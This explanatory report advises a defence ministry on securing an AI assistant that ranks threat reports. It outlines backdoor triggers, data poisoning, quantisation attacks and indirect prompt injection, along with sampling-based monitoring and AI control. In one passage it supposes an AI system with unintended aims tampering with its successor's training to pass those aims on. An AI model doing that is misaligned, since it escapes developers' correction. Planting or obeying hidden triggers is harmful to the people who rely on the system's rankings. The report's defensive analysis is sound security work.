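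These categories help assessors ask what access an attacker would need. For example, Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks on classifiers generally require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant the behaviour and then present the trigger. A customer that controls its inputs may therefore still be able to stop the attack after the training data has been tampered with. This doesn't help if the trigger occurs without anyone supplying it, as a date does.

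The classification also includes indirect prompt injection, which requires no tampering with the model. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an enemy could send the ministry a report with a hidden instruction for the assistant to treat the report as routine. According to Vassilev and colleagues, current defences don't fully protect against this, so designers may have to assume such attacks are possible whenever a model reads untrusted text.

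Other published frameworks cover different parts of an assessment. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. RAND's security levels grade how well a company protects its model weights. In October 2025, the Australian government and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on AI supply chains. Some developers, including Anthropic, now publish reports on the risks of their own models.

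| Framework | What it describes or measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by Vassilev and colleagues | Attackers' goals, access and knowledge, with known defences | Ordinary break-ins, accidents, and how much risk is acceptable |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques from real attacks and demonstrations | How often attacks happen, and accidents |
| RAND's security levels | The strongest attacker that a company could stop from stealing its weights | Tampering and loss of service |
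| Australian guidance | Questions for suppliers about data, models, software, hardware and services | Scores, pass marks and a fixed order of priority |
| Developers' risk reports | A company's own case that the risks of its model are acceptable | The customer's changes to the model and the setting in which it is used |

None of these gives the probability that a particular system will be attacked. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system. They also complain that researchers test defences under assumptions too different for anyone to compare the results reliably. New defences often look very strong until somebody tries an attack their inventors hadn't expected.

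A developer's risk report can include results from internal tests that no customer could run. But the developer chooses what to publish, and its executives may be among the people the customer is worried about. The report is most useful when outsiders have checked its evidence.

RAND's security levels give only partial reassurance about tampering. Strict control of logins helps against both theft and tampering, but some measures help only against theft. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a network makes weights hard to steal because the files are very large, but it doesn't stop 250 poisoned documents from coming in.

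The closest thing to an integrity scale is Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 proposal to add protections against tampering to RAND's levels 3, 4 and 5. They want NIST to develop these protections as part of a single voluntary standard that also covers theft. It would start at level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees, because protection against the strongest states still needs research. The standard would cover the origin of training data, records of each model version, the approval of changes, and ways to prove to customers which model and system prompt they are using. Until the proposal becomes a standard, a buyer can learn little from a supplier's RAND level about whether anyone has altered the model.

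### Who is most likely to attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to attack the integrity of a leading AI model. States have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotage. Their main restraint is the fear of retaliation if they are caught.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Employees already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but they risk prison. Banerjee and Aarne give terrorist groups the same rating but think these groups would be less likely to succeed. Most would have to rely on crude methods such as poisoning public data, unless better AI tools made them more skilled.

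Criminals who want money are not among the top candidates, though Banerjee and Aarne describe one way they could profit from tampering. A criminal could buy shares, then poison a model used by investment funds so that it favours those shares. But nobody could predict how the funds would respond to the model's advice, and regulators might notice the trades.

The list also includes AI systems with aims that their developers didn't intend. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those aims on. Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate how likely this is, but they think the models they knew of probably couldn't do it.

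These ratings are Banerjee and Aarne's judgements, not measured rates. They give no time period for "moderately likely" and don't say whether it refers to an attack on one company or on any company in the industry. Their reasons for the order are sensible, but they cite only one attack on an AI model outside a laboratory, the suspected poisoning of DeepSeek's R1. They treat the poisoning as established, but even if it were, a single case couldn't confirm a ranking.

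The list of likely saboteurs also concerns tampering with models at leading American developers, and a customer's list may look different. Criminals have little reason to alter a ministry's ranking assistant but good reason to steal the logins on the same servers, so the ministry should not neglect criminals just because they come low on the list.

### A hundredfold range in expected loss

Risk managers often multiply the probability of a failure by its cost to get an expected loss. Suppose a successful attack on an AI system would cost $200 million, and experts put the yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A new control would halve that probability and cost $300,000 a year.

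| Yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Yearly saving from the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $2 million | $1 million |

The expected loss at the bottom of the table is a hundred times the one at the top. The control pays for itself only if the probability is above

300,000 / (200,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.003, or about 1 in 333

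This is well inside the experts' range, so an organisation could justify either decision by choosing a convenient number.

Records are unlikely to narrow the range of estimates for the yearly probability of an attack on a system soon. Showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 10,000 would require following about 3,000 similar systems for ten years without seeing an attack. Even that would work only if every attack were detected, and a good backdoor is designed to avoid detection.

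Access, consequences and recovery give a firmer basis for decisions. An organisation can count the people who can change a model, and removing an unneeded login reduces the risk at almost no cost, however likely an attack is. A fallback that cut the cost of a failure from $200 million to $20 million would reduce the expected loss by 90% at every probability in the table. It would also help after a fire, a faulty chip or a bad update. Organisations have better records of such accidents, and protection against them may be enough to justify the expense of the fallback.

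The total budget still depends partly on a guess, but an organisation can at least check whether its decision would change between the two ends of the range. If it would, the organisation should consider whether it could survive the worst outcome, which can't be judged from an average loss of $20,000 a year.

### The ministry's assistant assessed

The ministry wants an analyst to see every urgent threat report within an hour. It receives 3,000 reports a day, and its eight analysts can handle 1,200 of them.

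People who already have access could do damage most easily. An administrator can change the assistant's instructions in minutes, and the contractor's staff choose the examples it learns from. A foreign state may be able to get text into the ministry's channels, which is enough to attempt prompt injection. To use a phrase as a trigger, the state would also have to poison the original model or recruit somebody with access to it. A state might be behind any of these attacks, but the ministry can restrict each route without knowing who would use it.

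The ministry should spend first on detecting wrong rankings, because a report ranked too low could go unnoticed until an attack happened, whereas everyone would know if the assistant stopped working.

Suppose that the analysts read the 600 reports at the top of the assistant's list, plus a random 120 of the other 2,400. A buried report then has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If an attacker buries one report every day, the chance that the analysts find at least one within 30 days is

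1 − 0.95^30 = 79%

Random checks would therefore probably expose a long campaign, but they would miss a single hidden report 95% of the time, and an attacker may need to hide only one.

The ministry could use a simple program to make a second list, ranking reports by the sender's own priority and a few fixed rules. Analysts could then read the top 300 reports from each list instead of the top 600 from one, so an attacker would have to push a report down both lists to hide it. The second list adds little protection against insiders if one administrator controls both programs.

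The ministry could test the whole system by inserting ten invented urgent reports a week and counting how many reach an analyst within the hour. This would reveal many faults in the model, the network and the screens, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the invented reports. An administrator could test the two-person rule by trying to change the instructions without a second person. Switching off the server without warning would show how long the fallback takes.

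All these tests must run on the version the analysts will use. Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could make the quantised model harmful even though the original looked harmless. If the contractor quantised the model to fit the ministry's servers, a clean result for the original is only weak evidence that the installed copy is safe.

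On this evidence, the ministry could reasonably let the assistant decide the order in which analysts read reports, but shouldn't let it delete reports or send out warnings on its own. This follows the approach Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, in which an organisation assumes a model may be compromised and restricts and monitors what it does. They describe it as the least developed of the defences they examine.

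The remaining danger is that an attacker hides one report on one important day. If the ministry can't accept that risk, people will have to check all 3,000 reports, which would take 20 analysts instead of eight. The officials who would answer for a missed warning, not the supplier, should decide between paying for 12 more analysts and accepting a risk that nobody can measure.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

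Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the systems' outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The duty to resist attackers covers outsiders more clearly than a provider's own executives, who may have full authority to make a change.

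These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category.

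The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry in an EU country couldn't rely on it to make the contractor secure the assistant. The developer of the underlying model might still have duties under Article 55 if that model is large enough.

The main US provisions are in the annual defence law for 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence secretary 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must deal with model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The secretary also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the department's defences and on its use of unauthorised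 AI software.

Section 1513 comes closer to covering all three threats. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a framework for cyber and physical security that covers insiders, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of protection against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The list of topics doesn't include loss of service, but it isn't exhaustive.

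Once the Pentagon has developed the framework, it must put these requirements into its procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The law by itself therefore gives contractors no new security checklist. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a progress report within 180 days. It also covers only companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department, so it leaves out the developer of a free open-weight model that a contractor downloads.

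Another part of the same law requires a framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon develops or buys. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives a deadline of June 2027 and says the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Until then, Pentagon buyers must make many of these judgements without a common departmental test.

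Section 6601 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) assigns the National Security Agency to produce guidance on protecting AI. The assignment quoted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* concerns "technology theft by nation-state adversaries", while Lawfare describes the guidance as also covering sabotage. Unlike a contract, the guidance doesn't bind companies.

Section 1532 restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to Legis1, it names DeepSeek and the investment firm High Flyer, and allows waivers. A rule based on origin is simpler to apply and does not require proof of intent, but it does not protect against a backdoor in an American model. The law on supply chain risks can exclude American suppliers too, as in the Anthropic case.

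The next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) might produce some of the missing figures on how often attacks happen. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the version the House passed on 22 July 2026 would create a Pentagon programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The bill then stalled in the Senate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's version with one from a Senate committee.

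### What a buyer could demand

Where the law sets no clear standard, a buyer can put its own requirements in the contract. Each should come with evidence that the buyer can check:

| Threat | What to demand | Evidence to ask for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A signed history of the model and its training, the right to inspect data and weights, and no automatic updates | Tests by an outside team on the exact version the buyer will install | The model has a trigger that nobody tried |
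| Insider sabotage | Two independent approvals for changes to data, weights, filters or instructions, and a log that administrators can't rewrite | An exercise in which an employee tries to make a change alone | The approvers work together, or an executive pressures both |
| External damage | A distant second site, error-correcting memory, and the buyer's own copy of its data | A timed recovery that the buyer watches | One attack hits both sites, or the outage outlasts the supplies |

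If the supplier hosts the model, the buyer also needs proof of what is running. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the checksum of the model in use with that of the approved version, preferably through hardware that the supplier's staff can't bypass. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare against. Until training ends, the buyer has to rely on records of the data and of who approved each change.

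The contract should specify what happens when a control fails. It might require the supplier to report a suspected compromise within 24 hours, preserve its logs and help the buyer return to an earlier version. Without such a clause, a supplier that discovers a poisoned dataset could take weeks to decide whether to tell anyone, while the ministry's analysts keep using the rankings.

Some of the buyer's demands create new risks. Outside inspectors need access to data and weights, which makes them insiders, and keeping a second copy at another site gives thieves another place to steal secrets from. The buyer can reduce these risks by letting inspectors work only on the supplier's premises and by encrypting the second copy.

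A small buyer may not be able to get any of this. Several ministries could negotiate together, or one could choose a less capable model from a supplier that accepts inspection. If the ministry has to use a model whose history it can't check, it should give the assistant less authority and keep more analysts.
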